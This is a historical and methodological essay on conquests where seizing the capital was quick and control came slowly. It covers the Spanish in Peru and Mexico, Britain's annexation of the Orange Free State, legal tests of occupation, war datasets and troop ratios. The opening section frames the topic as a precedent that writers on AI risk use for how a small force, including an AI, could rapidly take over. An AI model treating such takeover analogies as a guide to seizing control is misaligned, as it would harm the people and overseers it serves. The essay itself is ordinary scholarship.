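# Conquests in which the capital fell quickly and control came slowly

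## The two phases of a conquest

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's small Spanish force captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire. Forty years later, in 1572, the Spanish executed Túpac Amaru, the last Inca to rule independent territory.

Either event could be called the conquest of Peru, and many other conquests follow the same pattern. An invader captures the capital or the ruler within months but needs decades to make the rest of the country obey, and some invaders never manage it. Writers on AI risk use these conquests as precedents. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws on the Spanish in Mexico and Peru to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a very large region quickly.

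### Seizure and pacification

A *seizure* occurs when an invader takes the capital, or captures or kills the ruler. Historians can usually date a seizure to the month and often to the day. *Pacification* is the slower process by which a conqueror ends organised armed resistance and gets people across the territory to obey its orders.

"Pacification" is the conquerors' own word, and the Spanish crown chose it with some care. On 13 July 1573, less than ten months after Túpac Amaru's death, Philip II issued ordinances on the discovery, settlement and pacification of the Indies. Levesque translates part of them in *The History of Micronesia*. In article 29 the king forbids anyone to call discoveries "conquests", because the name might be used to excuse force against the Indians. Under later articles, if the inhabitants object to a Spanish settlement, the settlers ask several more times and then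 build it anyway. Once the town stands, they bring the people of the surrounding province into the Church and "to our obedience". Where preachers might meet a hostile reception, the Spanish first bring the sons of chiefs into the settlement and keep them as hostages, under the pretext of teaching them how to dress. In *The Laws of the Indies*, another translation of the ordinances, new towns may be built in places already "discovered, pacified, and subjected to our mandate".

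This vocabulary affects the dates given for a conquest, because once a crown counts a province as pacified, its officials record later fighting there as revolt, even by people who had never submitted. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a commercial study guide to the historian Matthew Restall's 2003 book of that name, gives an example from the book: Maya resistance to the conquest of Yucatán is still called the Great Maya Revolt.

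The *lag* is the time from the seizure of the capital to the date when the conquest is complete under a stated rule. Its length depends heavily on the rule, as a hypothetical case shows.

### Three months and thirty years

Suppose a kingdom has ten provinces. An invader lands and, in the third month, takes the capital and the province around it. Three more provinces submit within the year because their governors would rather serve the invader than lose their posts. Another four submit in year five, after hard campaigns, and a ninth in year twelve. The tenth, a highland district under a cousin of the dead king, submits in year thirty.

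The invader took three months to seize the one government that could give orders to all ten provinces, and thirty years to reach the point where no province could refuse the invader's orders. The kingdom can therefore be said to have fallen in three months, and the conquest to have taken thirty years. Under the stricter rule that every province must obey, control lagged the seizure by twenty-nine years and nine months. The typical province submitted in year five, which neither figure reflects.

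The cousin's district is a *holdout*, an organised group that keeps territory and its own rulers after the seizure. The invader can also fail to control a province that has no holdout. For example, the invader might have a garrison in the main town of the ninth province from year two, while the villages an hour's walk away pay no tax and hand over no fugitives until year twelve. The invader's maps would show the province as conquered for those ten years, but the invader would lack *effective control*, which is the ability to have orders obeyed in a place from day to day, as opposed to a claim to rule it.

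The phrase "effective control" comes from the law of military occupation. Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, points out that it appears in no treaty. Lawyers developed it to interpret Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, under which an occupation extends only as far as the hostile army has established its authority and can exercise it. Ferraro also quotes the Institute of International Law's 1880 manual, which sets two conditions. The old state must have ceased, in fact, to exercise its ordinary authority, and the invader must be the only power able to keep order.

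These conditions match the two phases fairly well. Seizing the capital can meet the first condition within days, at least in the surrounding area. The second takes longer to meet, and until then people in some districts may not obey any authority.

Military lawyers apply the distinction place by place. *Occupation*, a chapter of the US Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare, treats any part of a country where people resist as under invasion for as long as the resistance lasts. On this reading, the tenth province is under invasion for thirty years, even though the same army has long occupied neighboring provinces.

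The law gives no figure for how much control is enough. Ferraro cites the jurist Yoram Dinstein, who says the answer depends on terrain and population density, among other things. The 2003 war in Iraq was recent and heavily documented, yet Ferraro calls it extremely difficult to fix the day the occupation began, because fighting continued and the coalition's authority over parts of the country was uncertain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with these rules, defines occupation in *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* as effective control, without consent, over territory to which the occupier has no sovereign title, whereas a conqueror claims that title. Historians can use the legal test to measure control in the sixteenth century, long before the test was written down, but they cannot use it to determine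 when a claim to own the country succeeded.

### Which date is the conquest?

Historians of Spanish America have largely given up the early end date for conquests. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the subject and concludes that accounts of conquest can no longer stop in 1521, when the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan fell, or in 1533, when Atahualpa died. Dyck summarizes one of them, by Stefan Rinke, as arguing that what people call the conquest of Mexico was really the conquest of Tenochtitlan. Another, by R. Alan Covey, extends the conquest of Peru to include the work of colonial administrators, who burned land titles and moved people off their traditional lands.

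Restall goes further than either. In a passage that Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012) reproduces, he argues that the Spanish saw the conquest as one dramatic event, while native peoples experienced a long process of negotiation and accommodation. From the perspective of people in the self-governing communities of central Mexico (the *altepetl*) and the Andes (the *ayllu*), the conquest could never be complete as long as those communities survived.

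That rule is very demanding, since few empires would count as complete if local self-government had to end. Restall's own evidence also counts against using it as the only rule. He writes in the same passage that the Spanish did not, in general, try to rule native communities directly. The settlers were artisans and professionals who did not farm, and they wanted communities that governed themselves and kept supplying labour and food. A conqueror who left a village its elders because he needed its maize would still have considered the village conquered.

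The choice of territory matters as much as the choice of rule. Restall's unconquered peoples include the Seminoles of Florida, who were still fighting the Spanish when the United States took over the colony, and the Charrúa of Uruguay, whom the president of the new republic ordered massacred in the 1830s. Neither people had been subjects of Atahualpa or the Aztec rulers. Their cases show that Spain never finished conquering Spanish America, but not how long it took to subdue the Inca Empire after capturing its ruler.

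There is still a case for dating a conquest to the fall of the capital. Seizing the capital may decide who will win, leaving everyone else to choose only how long to resist and on what terms to surrender. Whether it did so in a particular case depends on whether any remaining force could still have driven the invader out, which the length of the later fighting does not show.

### Is the pattern general?

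Mexico and Peru became famous because the seizures were spectacular and the conquests lasted. Failed expeditions get less attention, so the well-known cases are a sample selected partly for success. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought in Mexico and Guatemala, tried in 1534 and 1535 to take the northern part of the Inca Empire. After a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes, he found that a rival Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. According to Dyck, most histories of the conquest of Peru mention the episode only in passing. The Welsers, a banking family from Augsburg, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556, and histories of Latin America mostly ignore them or cover them briefly.

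The selection could also have the opposite effect. A country that submits entirely within a month of losing its capital leaves no long war to write about, so the remembered cases may exaggerate the usual lag between taking the capital and controlling the country. Only a list of cases chosen without regard to outcome can show which effect is larger.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic. The capital falls on one date, but the conquest is complete only when the last province submits, and the latest of many dates tends to be late. Suppose that each province has a one-in-ten chance of resisting for more than twenty years, independently of the others. In a kingdom of three provinces, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. With ten provinces it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The chance rises only because there are more provinces, so a historian who divides the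 same territory into smaller units will raise it again. Independence is a simplification, since real provinces watch one another. A long lag needs a special explanation only where it is longer than expected for a country of that size.

### Where the delay comes from

The explanations for the lag fall roughly into two kinds, those in which the conqueror could not finish the conquest and those in which it did not care to. Difficult terrain and a shortage of soldiers are explanations of the first kind. *Indirect rule*, government through local authorities who keep their posts in return for obedience, is one of the second. It costs little, and a holdout in poor country that raids nobody may not be worth sending an army against. Reinforcements should shorten the lag if the conqueror lacked strength. If it lacked interest, a holdout might last for decades and then collapse in one season, once somebody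 found a reason to attack it.

The Spanish colonial system worked best among settled farming communities that already had a political organisation, as Restall notes in a passage reproduced by Far Outliers, and the Spanish concentrated their efforts there. The regions they took late or never took therefore differed from the others before any Spaniard arrived. A simple comparison of provinces taken early and late would mix the effects of those differences with the effects of anything the conqueror did.

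### Kinds of evidence

The main sources for the older conquests are chronicles, narratives by participants and later writers, and colonial administrative papers. Chronicles tend to date the completion of a conquest too early. Conquistadors wrote to the crown for licences and rewards, and Francisco de Montejo's request for royal approval of his Yucatán expedition exaggerated how much of the area Spaniards already controlled, according to SuperSummary's summary of Restall. A further difficulty with Peru is that few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule, and Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts, as Covey warns in the book that Dyck reviews.

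Administrative records can show that a conquest took longer than previously thought. The second and third books of the town council of Santiago de Guatemala, which scholars had long believed lost, are in the library of the Hispanic Society of America in New York. W. George Lovell, Christopher Lutz and Wendy Kramer used them to show that Cahí Ymox, a king of the Kaqchikel Maya, led a second uprising against the Spanish between 1533 and 1535. Pedro de Alvarado, who is popularly credited with conquering Guatemala, spent only about six and a half years in the region between 1523 and 1541, and his brother Jorge brought more of it under Spanish control than he did.

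Archaeology offers a check on both. David Carballo, another of the historians in Dyck's review, used the remains of buildings at Ixtacamaxtitlán, in Mexico, to challenge the conquistador Bernal Díaz's claims about skull racks and military equipment. Excavation is better for testing claims about what a place contained than for establishing the year its people began to obey.

Research on modern wars adds counts of violent events, statistical studies of many conflicts, and occasional natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule exposes some places but not others to what is being studied.

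| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and theoretical reasoning | Which conditions a claim of control has to meet, and why they might arrive at different times | How long any actual conquest took |
| Chronicles | The order of events, and what the writer wanted readers to believe | How far control reached beyond the places the writer knew or cared about |
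| Administrative records | Where officials collected tax, held courts and met refusals | Conditions in districts that had no officials |
| Event counts | Whether fighting rose or fell, and where | Whether a quiet district obeys the conqueror or has never seen him |
| Comparison of cases | Whether a proposed cause appears with long lags and is missing from short ones | Which cause did the work, when the cases differ in several ways |
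| Statistics | Whether a pattern holds across many wars | Anything finer than the start and end dates in the data |
| Natural experiments | The effect of one factor, with most rival explanations removed | Whether the effect would be the same in another country or century |

The longest lags between the fall of a capital and control of the country come from periods when nobody kept monthly counts of attacks, so estimates of them rely on chronicles and other surviving documents. The best-measured wars are recent, and in several of them the invader left before the lag could reach thirty years. An estimate that combines the two groups mixes different kinds of conqueror as well as different centuries.

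## Rules for dating when a conquest is complete

On 13 March 1900 a British army under Lord Roberts occupied Bloemfontein, the capital of the Orange Free State. The Free State and its northern neighbour, the South African Republic (Transvaal), were republics of the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent. Both had been at war with Britain since 1899. On 28 May Roberts proclaimed that Britain had conquered and annexed the Free State. The next day Free State troops inflicted heavy losses on a British force at Biddulphsberg, and they kept fighting until 31 May 1902.

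Britain conquered the Orange Free State in eleven weeks or in more than two years, depending on the rule used to date the conquest. In *Die Britse veroweringsaanspraak op die Oranje-Vrystaat, 1900*, the legal historians de Bruin, Wessels and Henning (2011) tested Britain's claim of conquest against the international law of the time. Their evidence covers only one republic, but in enough detail to apply most of the usual rules to the same events.

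### Dates that a conqueror can announce

The simplest rule dates the conquest to the *capture of the capital or ruler*. Soldiers and chroniclers have long favored this rule, and so did Roberts. According to Leo Amery, a journalist who edited a history of the war, Roberts tried to take the republics' capitals as fast as possible to break the Boers' morale. The rule is mistaken because a government can survive the loss of its seat. The Free State's president, M. T. Steyn, moved to temporary seats such as Kroonstad, and the war continued after the British occupied Kroonstad too.

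A *formal surrender or treaty* requires the agreement of somebody on the losing side, but the person who signs may not be able to make everyone else comply. On 29 July 1900 M. Prinsloo surrendered the main Free State army, which the British had partly surrounded in the Brandwater Basin. His officers were electing a commander that day, and hours after the surrender they chose his rival, P. H. Roux. Roux protested to the British that Prinsloo had no authority to surrender. The British general rejected the argument, and over the following days more than 4,100 men gave themselves up. Over a thousand others ignored the surrender and escaped.

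Surrenders by individuals are even weaker evidence that a conquest is complete. Roberts had promised Boers who surrendered voluntarily that they could return to their farms, according to South African History Online's *28 May 1900*. Within weeks of Prinsloo's surrender, the Free State's commander-in-chief, Christiaan de Wet, had recruited enough men to bring his force to about 2,500. De Bruin and colleagues think many of the recruits had probably already submitted to the British.

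Under the rule of *annexation*, the conquest is complete when the conqueror proclaims the territory its own. Lawyers around 1900 treated such a proclamation as necessary before a conquered state ceased to exist. The rule's obvious flaw is that the conqueror chooses the date. Roberts backdated his proclamation to 24 May, Queen Victoria's birthday, and gave no grounds for the claim of conquest. On 18 May the government's legal advisers, Finlay and Carson (1900), noted in *Law Officers to Colonial Office* that the Colonial Office had cited "military reasons" for its wishes about the annexation, so they knew that the timing did not depend only on the state of the country.

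### Dates that depend on who is obeyed

Under the rule of *effective authority* in Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army" (quoted in *Occupation*). RULAC's *Military occupation*, a page of an online guide to the classification of armed conflicts, adds that occupation is a question of fact and does not depend on what the parties believe or whether the invasion was lawful. A proclamation is therefore not proof of occupation under this rule. Ferraro calls the definition "somewhat vague", and it is hardest to apply where two armies move through the same district. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise de Bruin and colleagues use heavily, did not think an occupier had to garrison a whole country, which would be impossible in a large one. On their reading of him, the test is which side carries out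 the functions of a state in a district, whether or not defending troops are present. Even a full occupation leaves the old state's sovereignty in place.

*Regular collection of tax or tribute* is a practical version of the same test, since collecting revenue is a function of the state and tends to leave financial records. The collection must be regular because an army can extort a single payment from almost anyone it can reach. Even regular payment can mislead, since a highland chief might send the conqueror silver every year to keep officials out of the valley, and a village between two armies might pay both.

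The term *subjugation* dates from a period when international law allowed a victor to acquire a country by destroying its state. Writers also used the Latin *debellatio*, roughly "warring down". Oppenheim defined subjugation as the extinction of one belligerent through war, followed by annexation of its territory. Coleman Phillipson, who wrote on the termination of wars, required occupation, subjugation and proclamation.

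The lawyers whom de Bruin and colleagues compare could not agree on how dead the old state had to be. For Thomas Baty, there was no subjugation while a state still had an army actively fighting in the field, although he allowed that an invader might conquer particular areas. J. M. Spaight held that sovereignty could not change hands before the war was over. John Westlake looked instead for the destruction of the organisation that carried out the functions of the state. Sherston Baker was more generous to the conqueror. In his view a state could be subjugated once it had no prospect of freeing its occupied territory, even if it fought on out of pride. (Baker's test comes closer to dating the moment when the outcome was settled, a different matter from the completion of control.)

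Phillipson's own test was whether the remaining resistance was still organised, which leads to another rule, *defeat of the last organised rival*. This rule is easier to apply than a theory of when states cease to exist. But it lets the most stubborn group determine the date for the whole country, and the rival may be outside the country. After De Wet crossed into the Transvaal in August 1900, the Free State briefly held very few organised opponents of the British. A historian who dated the conquest to that point would have missed almost two years of war.

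### Counting the dead

Researchers who compare hundreds of wars cannot investigate who governed each area, so they mostly date a conquest's completion by *a fall in violence below a threshold*. The two dominant datasets in the field use very different thresholds.

The Correlates of War Project, which David Singer and Mel Small began, lists wars since 1816. Its rules, which Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, sets out, require sustained combat between organised forces and at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. A war ends in one of three ways:

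- a truce or other agreement stops combat for a year or more;
- one side's apparent defeat stops combat for a year or more, without a formal surrender;
- twelve months pass with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, in which case the end date is the last day on which the previous twelve months' total still reached 1,000.

The Correlates of War Project ignores the date of a peace treaty unless it coincides with the end of combat. If a truce interrupts the fighting for more than thirty days but no more than a year, the coders subtract the interval from the war's duration. If fighting resumes after more than a year, they record a new war. According to the project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007*, the current lists of wars between states and of wars between a state and an outside non-state opponent are both version 4.0 and end in 2007. The list of wars within states is version 5.1 and runs to 2014.

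The main dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), produced with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), starts in 1946. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets the threshold for an active conflict in the current version, 26.1, at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year between a government and one opponent. A conflict with 1,000 or more deaths in a year is labelled a war. An episode ends when an active year is followed by one with fewer than 25 deaths. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, thirty between June and September make a conflict active, while thirty spread from November to February may not register in either year.

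Suppose an invader takes a capital after a bloody campaign and then faces an insurgency that kills 300 fighters a year for twenty years. Under the Correlates of War rules, the war ends within about a year of the campaign, while under the Uppsala rules the conflict lasts another two decades. Both results are valid, but a lag taken from one dataset cannot be compared with one from the other.

Both projects also leave out much of what pacification involves. Correlates of War counts only the deaths of armed personnel, including deaths from disease in the war zone. Its definition of combat excludes massacres of disarmed prisoners and long pursuits in which troops die of disease without meeting the enemy. For wars against non-state opponents, it originally counted only deaths on the state's side, because the others "often went uncounted or unrecorded" (Small and Singer, quoted in Sarkees). A colonial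 campaign could therefore kill thousands of local fighters and still fall below the threshold. When the project began counting deaths on both sides, the number of such wars it recorded rose significantly.

A drop in deaths does not show who won. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) has a separate outcome called "low activity", which may reflect a government's military success or a decision by the rebels to negotiate or reorganise. The Algerian rebel group GIA has this outcome for 2003, although it carried out occasional attacks in the next two years.

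### One conquest, two wars

In these datasets, the fall of a government can end one war and start another. Correlates of War classifies each war by its main combatants and never places the same fighting in two categories. When an invader defeats a state's government and irregular forces continue the fight, the coders end the war between states and begin an "extra-state" war, which is fought between a state and a non-state opponent outside its borders. Sarkees lists the invasion of Iraq as a war between states from 19 March to 2 May 2003, and a separate war, "Iraqi Resistance", from 3 May. The invasion of Afghanistan ends on 22 December 2001 and "Afghan Resistance" begins on 23 December. Vietnam's war with Cambodia ends on 8 January 1979, and the "Khmer Insurgency" that starts the next day lasts more than ten years.

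The file of wars between states lists the invasion of Iraq as lasting 45 days. The delay in gaining control is recorded in another file, under another name. Durations measured from the first file alone will make conquests look quick only because of how the coders divide them.

Uppsala's coders also mark a break when the capital changes hands, but for a different reason. Pettersson defines a government as "the party controlling the capital of a state", so a successful seizure changes which side counts as the government and which as the opposition. This definition retains the oldest and crudest dating rule, which relies on the fall of the capital. Kreutz gives a brief example from Romania, where rebels ousted the Ceaușescu regime on 23 December 1989. For the last two days of fighting, the dataset treats the forces still loyal to Ceaușescu as a new insurgent organisation.

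The start and end dates are explicit, but some of the other Correlates of War codings are less reliable. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* reapplied the project's criteria to its 95 wars between states and found that more than 30 per cent needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part, who won, or whether there had been a war at all.

### The Free State under each rule

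The table measures every lag from the occupation of Bloemfontein on 13 March 1900.

| Rule | Date of completion | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of the capital | 13 March 1900 | None |
| Annexation | 28 May 1900, backdated to 24 May | 76 days, or 72 |
| Surrender of the main army | 30 July 1900 | 139 days |
| Subjugation, according to Oppenheim and Phillipson | During 1901 | About 10 to 22 months |
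| Effective authority | Before 6 August 1901 according to the British commander; not yet on 15 August 1901 according to Steyn | Under 17 months, or over 17 months |
| Subjugation, on Baty's and Spaight's tests | 31 May 1902 | 809 days |
| Defeat of the last organised rival | 31 May 1902 | 809 days |
| Peace agreement | 31 May 1902 | 809 days |
| Correlates of War threshold | 31 May 1902, or earlier if battle deaths in the final year fell below 1,000 | At most 809 days |

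The table has no row for the tax rule because that rule needs revenue accounts for each district, and de Bruin and colleagues study armies and law rather than revenue. The Transvaal would have the same final date. Roberts later took its capital, Pretoria, and by 30 November 1900 *Law Officers to Colonial Office* (Law Officers' Department, 1900) was discussing the obligations of both "late Republics" after their annexation.

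Lawyers called the Free State annexation premature because a valid proclamation had to follow conquest and subjugation. On 28 May neither had happened. Steyn's government still existed and had about 7,000 men in the field in the east. On 31 May they forced a British detachment near Lindley to surrender, and on 7 June de Wet captured ammunition and supplies worth more than £100,000 at Roodewal. By the middle of June the British occupied nearly all of the country except the east, but Amery admitted that there were few occupied areas where they could enforce obedience or protect people who obeyed them.

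Prinsloo's surrender made the British case much stronger. Steyn himself conceded a year later that almost the whole country had been in British hands at that point. But Roberts had proclaimed the annexation before the surrender. A second proclamation would have meant admitting that the first was void, and the British never issued one. On Oppenheim's view they didn't need to, since he thought a defective annexation could become valid later, once the conqueror met the conditions.

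The early date was useful because, in Oppenheim's view, a conqueror could treat those still fighting after subjugation as rebels. Lord Kitchener, who had succeeded Roberts, complained in his proclamation of 6 August 1901 that the Boers were damaging the property of their own king. Maya resistance had been relabelled a revolt in the same way. Britain nevertheless continued to recognise de Wet's men as belligerents, with the rights of soldiers.

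Kitchener's proclamation and Steyn's reply of 15 August were both written for effect, but they agree that Kitchener held the capital, the railways and the towns near them. Much of the dispute is over whether holding these places amounts to holding the country. Kitchener claimed the capital, the main towns and the whole railway network, and described his opponents as too few and too disorganised to offer real military resistance. Steyn replied that in the rest of the Free State Boer commandos were in control and his own magistrates kept order, and that Kitchener's jurisdiction reached only as far as his guns could fire.

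Oppenheim and Phillipson dated the conquest to 1901 on grounds close to Kitchener's. Phillipson thought Boer numbers had become insignificant by then, but the final count makes that doubtful. The Free State had between 4,000 and 5,000 men under arms in the weeks after Prinsloo's surrender, and 6,455 surrendered at the peace. These figures come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same men, but they do not suggest that the army was shrinking.

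### Which rule for which question

Most disputes over the date of a conquest mix up three questions.

The first question is who is legally sovereign. Treaties and the law of subjugation and annexation settle this, and the answer determines who inherits the old state's debts, even where the new sovereign cannot police the territory. In 1903 a Transvaal court accepted both the conquest and the war that followed it. Its judgment in *Van Deventer v Hancke and Mossop* treated the Boers who signed the peace as leaders of a force with belligerent rights, whose state Britain had carefully avoided recognising. On this view, the republic ceased to exist while its army was still fighting.

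The effective authority and tax rules show who is obeyed, and they have to be applied district by district. The violence thresholds and the rule of the last organised rival show whether the fighting has ended. Most errors come from using one kind of rule to answer the other question. The Cape Colony was already British in August 1900 and, by Steyn's account, entirely quiet and free of commandos. A year later commandos operated at will over large areas of it.

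Obedience is the most useful of the three rules for comparing conquests, because the conqueror cannot simply announce it and a quiet district does not automatically count as loyal. It also takes the most work to measure. Where the evidence is too thin to measure obedience, the defeat of the last organised rival is a reasonable substitute, as long as readers do not take it for the date when most people came under the conqueror's rule.

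### If a conquest is never complete

One could object that any date for the completion of a conquest is arbitrary, since some resistance or self-rule always survives. Restall's argument that conquest stayed incomplete while native communities governed themselves lends some support to this objection.

A rule for dating conquest can't demand total obedience, because no established government gets that at home, and the lawyers did not require it of a conqueror. According to de Bruin and colleagues, W. E. Hall's test was whether the invader's control was comparable to that of an independent state within its own territory. A conqueror can pass that test even if there are bandits in the hills and tax evasion in the towns. The standard varies with the country, so a conqueror can complete the conquest without taxing highlands that the old king never taxed.

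An unfinished conquest still provides a usable measurement. If an invader leaves after nine years without gaining control, the lag is "more than nine years", and statisticians have routine methods for handling durations known only to exceed some figure.

The objection is harder to answer where control comes and goes. The British held nearly all of the Free State in August 1900 and, if Steyn was right, had lost most of the countryside a year later. One remedy is to borrow the twelve-month condition from Correlates of War and count a district as controlled only if control lasts a year. On Steyn's evidence, the occupation of August 1900 would then not count, but control from the peace of May 1902 would. A district that changed hands every few months would have no completion date, and a historian should leave its entry blank.

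## Why a capital can be taken faster than a country can be ruled

Lord Roberts could march his army to Bloemfontein as a single body. To govern the Orange Free State, the British had to keep that army divided among many places, while the Boers chose where to attack.

That is the simplest explanation for the lag between seizing the capital and controlling the country. Five others concern information, bargaining, the structure of the defeated state, terrain, and quarrels among the conquerors. They often operate together, but each implies that different conquests should take longest.

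### Numbers

An army can storm a capital if it is stronger than the defenders for a few days, but keeping order takes a force that is large relative to the population, because it has to protect civilians from insurgents and stop civilians from supplying them. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, estimated the size needed from the ratio of soldiers and police, counted together, to residents in past operations. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a country of ten million people.

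| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| United Nations in Cambodia | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| India in Punjab | 5.7 | 57,000 |
| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | 200,000 |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | About 20 | 200,000 |

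Suppose one million of the country's ten million people live in the capital. (In the five Latin American countries Quinlivan lists, the capital held between 8 and 20 per cent of the population.) At 20 personnel per 1,000 residents, an invader needs 20,000 to secure the capital and another 180,000 for the rest of the country. With only 20,000, it can hold the capital firmly, but it has 2 per 1,000 across the whole country, slightly below the ratio of police to residents in the peacetime United States.

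A conqueror must also keep its garrison in place. If soldiers serve tours of *T* months and a fraction *f* of the army is deployed at any time, each soldier has *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* months between tours. With six-month tours and a fifth of the army deployed, that is 24 months. At that rate, a garrison of 200,000 requires an army of a million. Quinlivan made the same fivefold calculation for Iraq in a later essay, quoted at length in Belton's *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (2003). Conquerors who settle in the country do not need the other four-fifths of the army, because they do not rotate their soldiers home.

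Afghanistan seems to show the difference between the two phases, though a common comparison of troop numbers overstates it. Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) says that 300 US special forces brought down the Taliban government and that 15,000 American and allied soldiers were there afterwards, fifty times as many. The 300 had air power and fought alongside an Afghan army, the Northern Alliance. The first number leaves out those Afghan fighters, so the true multiple was much smaller than fifty.

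The figure of 20 per 1,000 has become a standard. In the 1995 article, Quinlivan called his cases suggestive rather than definitive and said that enough troops are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. In the later essay that Belton quotes, he went further and wrote that successful strategies had required at least 20 per 1,000. Britain kept up that ratio in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. The Malayan ratio would rise to about 58 per 1,000 if security personnel included the Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, says the standard rests on "questionable assumptions".

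In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman used a large set of counterinsurgency campaigns to test statistically whether success depends on reaching a threshold such as 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. He found that success became more common as the ratio rose, but only gradually, with no jump at 20. Factors other than force size accounted for most of the variation in outcomes. Such tests may understate how much troops help, because governments send more of them to harder wars.

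If the size of the occupying force is the main constraint, reinforcements should shorten the delay between taking the capital and controlling the country, and the most populous provinces should need the most people to control. Local recruits should help about as much as soldiers from home. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two-thirds of the full-time force.

### Information

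Even a large garrison achieves little if it does not know whom to arrest. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) uses this estimate to illustrate what Kalyvas calls the *identification problem*. Insurgents live among civilians and look like them, and the civilians who can identify them do not tell the garrison.

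Kalyvas divides a country at war into zones. In a zone of government control, troops and officials can move safely day and night. In a zone of insurgent control, the government cannot enter, tax or conscript. In the contested zone between them, a garrison may have nominal control, but insurgents can raid and take reprisals at night. In a conquest, the invader takes the government's place in this scheme.

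He also distinguishes *segmented* sovereignty, where each side fully rules its own territory, from *fragmented* sovereignty, where both have limited power over the same territory. If a cousin of the dead king still rules part of the highlands, sovereignty is segmented. It is closer to fragmented if villages ignore the garrison an hour's walk away and insurgents also give orders in those villages.

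Kalyvas's central claim is that people tend to collaborate with whoever controls the place where they live, whatever they thought of that side before the war. Control of a village grows in roughly the following way:

1. Soldiers arrive and stay. Helping the insurgents becomes more dangerous, and helping the garrison becomes safer.
2. Some villagers begin to denounce others, from conviction, fear or private grudges.
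3. With names, the garrison can use *selective violence*, which punishes individuals for what they have done. Other villagers learn that they can stay safe by obeying.
4. More people collaborate, and the garrison needs less force. If it stays for years, their loyalties may change as well.

A conqueror most needs informers in evenly contested villages, but few people there inform, because they may face the insurgents that same night. Kalyvas therefore expects selective violence, which depends on informers, mostly where one side is dominant but not fully in control. A side with complete control has little need of it.

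An army that can't identify its opponents may punish the whole village instead. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that this indiscriminate violence is often counterproductive, and that armies use it partly because it takes far fewer resources than targeting individuals. Villagers who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey.

The strongest evidence for his theory is that governments tend to hold cities even when the inhabitants favour the other side. During the American Civil War, people in occupied Southern towns were intensely hostile to Federal troops but posed less of a threat to them than people elsewhere in the occupied South. Loyalties can also change under occupation. After Nationalist troops occupied one Spanish town, the number of inhabitants who neglected their Easter duties fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear probably explains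 most of that drop, but the next generation was solidly Nationalist.

The historian Vladimir Brovkin, whom Kalyvas quotes, instead explains control by people's preferences. He argues that in the Russian Civil War, 100,000 soldiers could not have taken control of a territory of 40 million people in three months unless its inhabitants resented the previous administration. That army had 2.5 soldiers per 1,000 people. Kalyvas accepts that collaboration can produce control as well as result from it, and that preferences matter early in a war, but he claims that control matters more as the war goes on. Many of his examples are anecdotes from civil wars, which can illustrate this claim but give little indication of the size of the effect.

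If control comes slowly mainly because information is lacking, soldiers who stay in villages should speed it up more than the same number who sweep through and leave. Obedience should spread outwards from the garrisons and collapse where a garrison leaves early.

### Bargaining

A conqueror could avoid much of this work if somebody surrendered the whole country and made everyone else comply. This argument draws on the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys lives and resources, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to more fighting. They may still fight because they disagree about who would win, or because one side cannot trust the other to keep its word. In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) try to combine Fearon's work with that of Kalyvas in a single model.

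A ruler can order his governors to lay down their arms and punish those who refuse. If the invader kills him, it may have to settle with each governor separately, because none of them can speak for the others. Capturing him may not help either, since his governors can treat any order he gives as his captor's. When the Boer general Marthinus Prinsloo surrendered in 1900, not all of his own men accepted it.

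The governors also have to believe that the conqueror will keep his promises. Suppose a governor values independence at 100 and keeping his post under the conqueror at 60. Fighting takes away 20 whether he wins or loses, and defeat leaves him with nothing else. If he trusts the conqueror completely, he fights only if 100*p* − 20 > 60, where *p* is his chance of winning, so *p* must be above 80 per cent. If he sees an even chance that the conqueror will break the deal and leave him with nothing, submission is worth only 30, and he fights if *p* is above 50 per cent. A conqueror who kills a ruler after accepting his submission may therefore gain one province but make all the others harder to win over.

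On this account, control should soon follow the capture of the capital where a recognised authority survives to make peace, and resistance should otherwise end piecemeal. The Free State fits the first prediction, since its remaining forces surrendered once its leaders made peace in 1902. But they had been fighting for over two years, so exhaustion may explain their surrender just as well as their leaders' authority does.

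### Hierarchy

A conqueror who removes a ruler may still inherit the ruler's officials. Niccolò Machiavelli gave the classic version of this argument in chapter 4 of *The Prince*, where he asks why the Persian Empire did not rebel against Alexander's successors.

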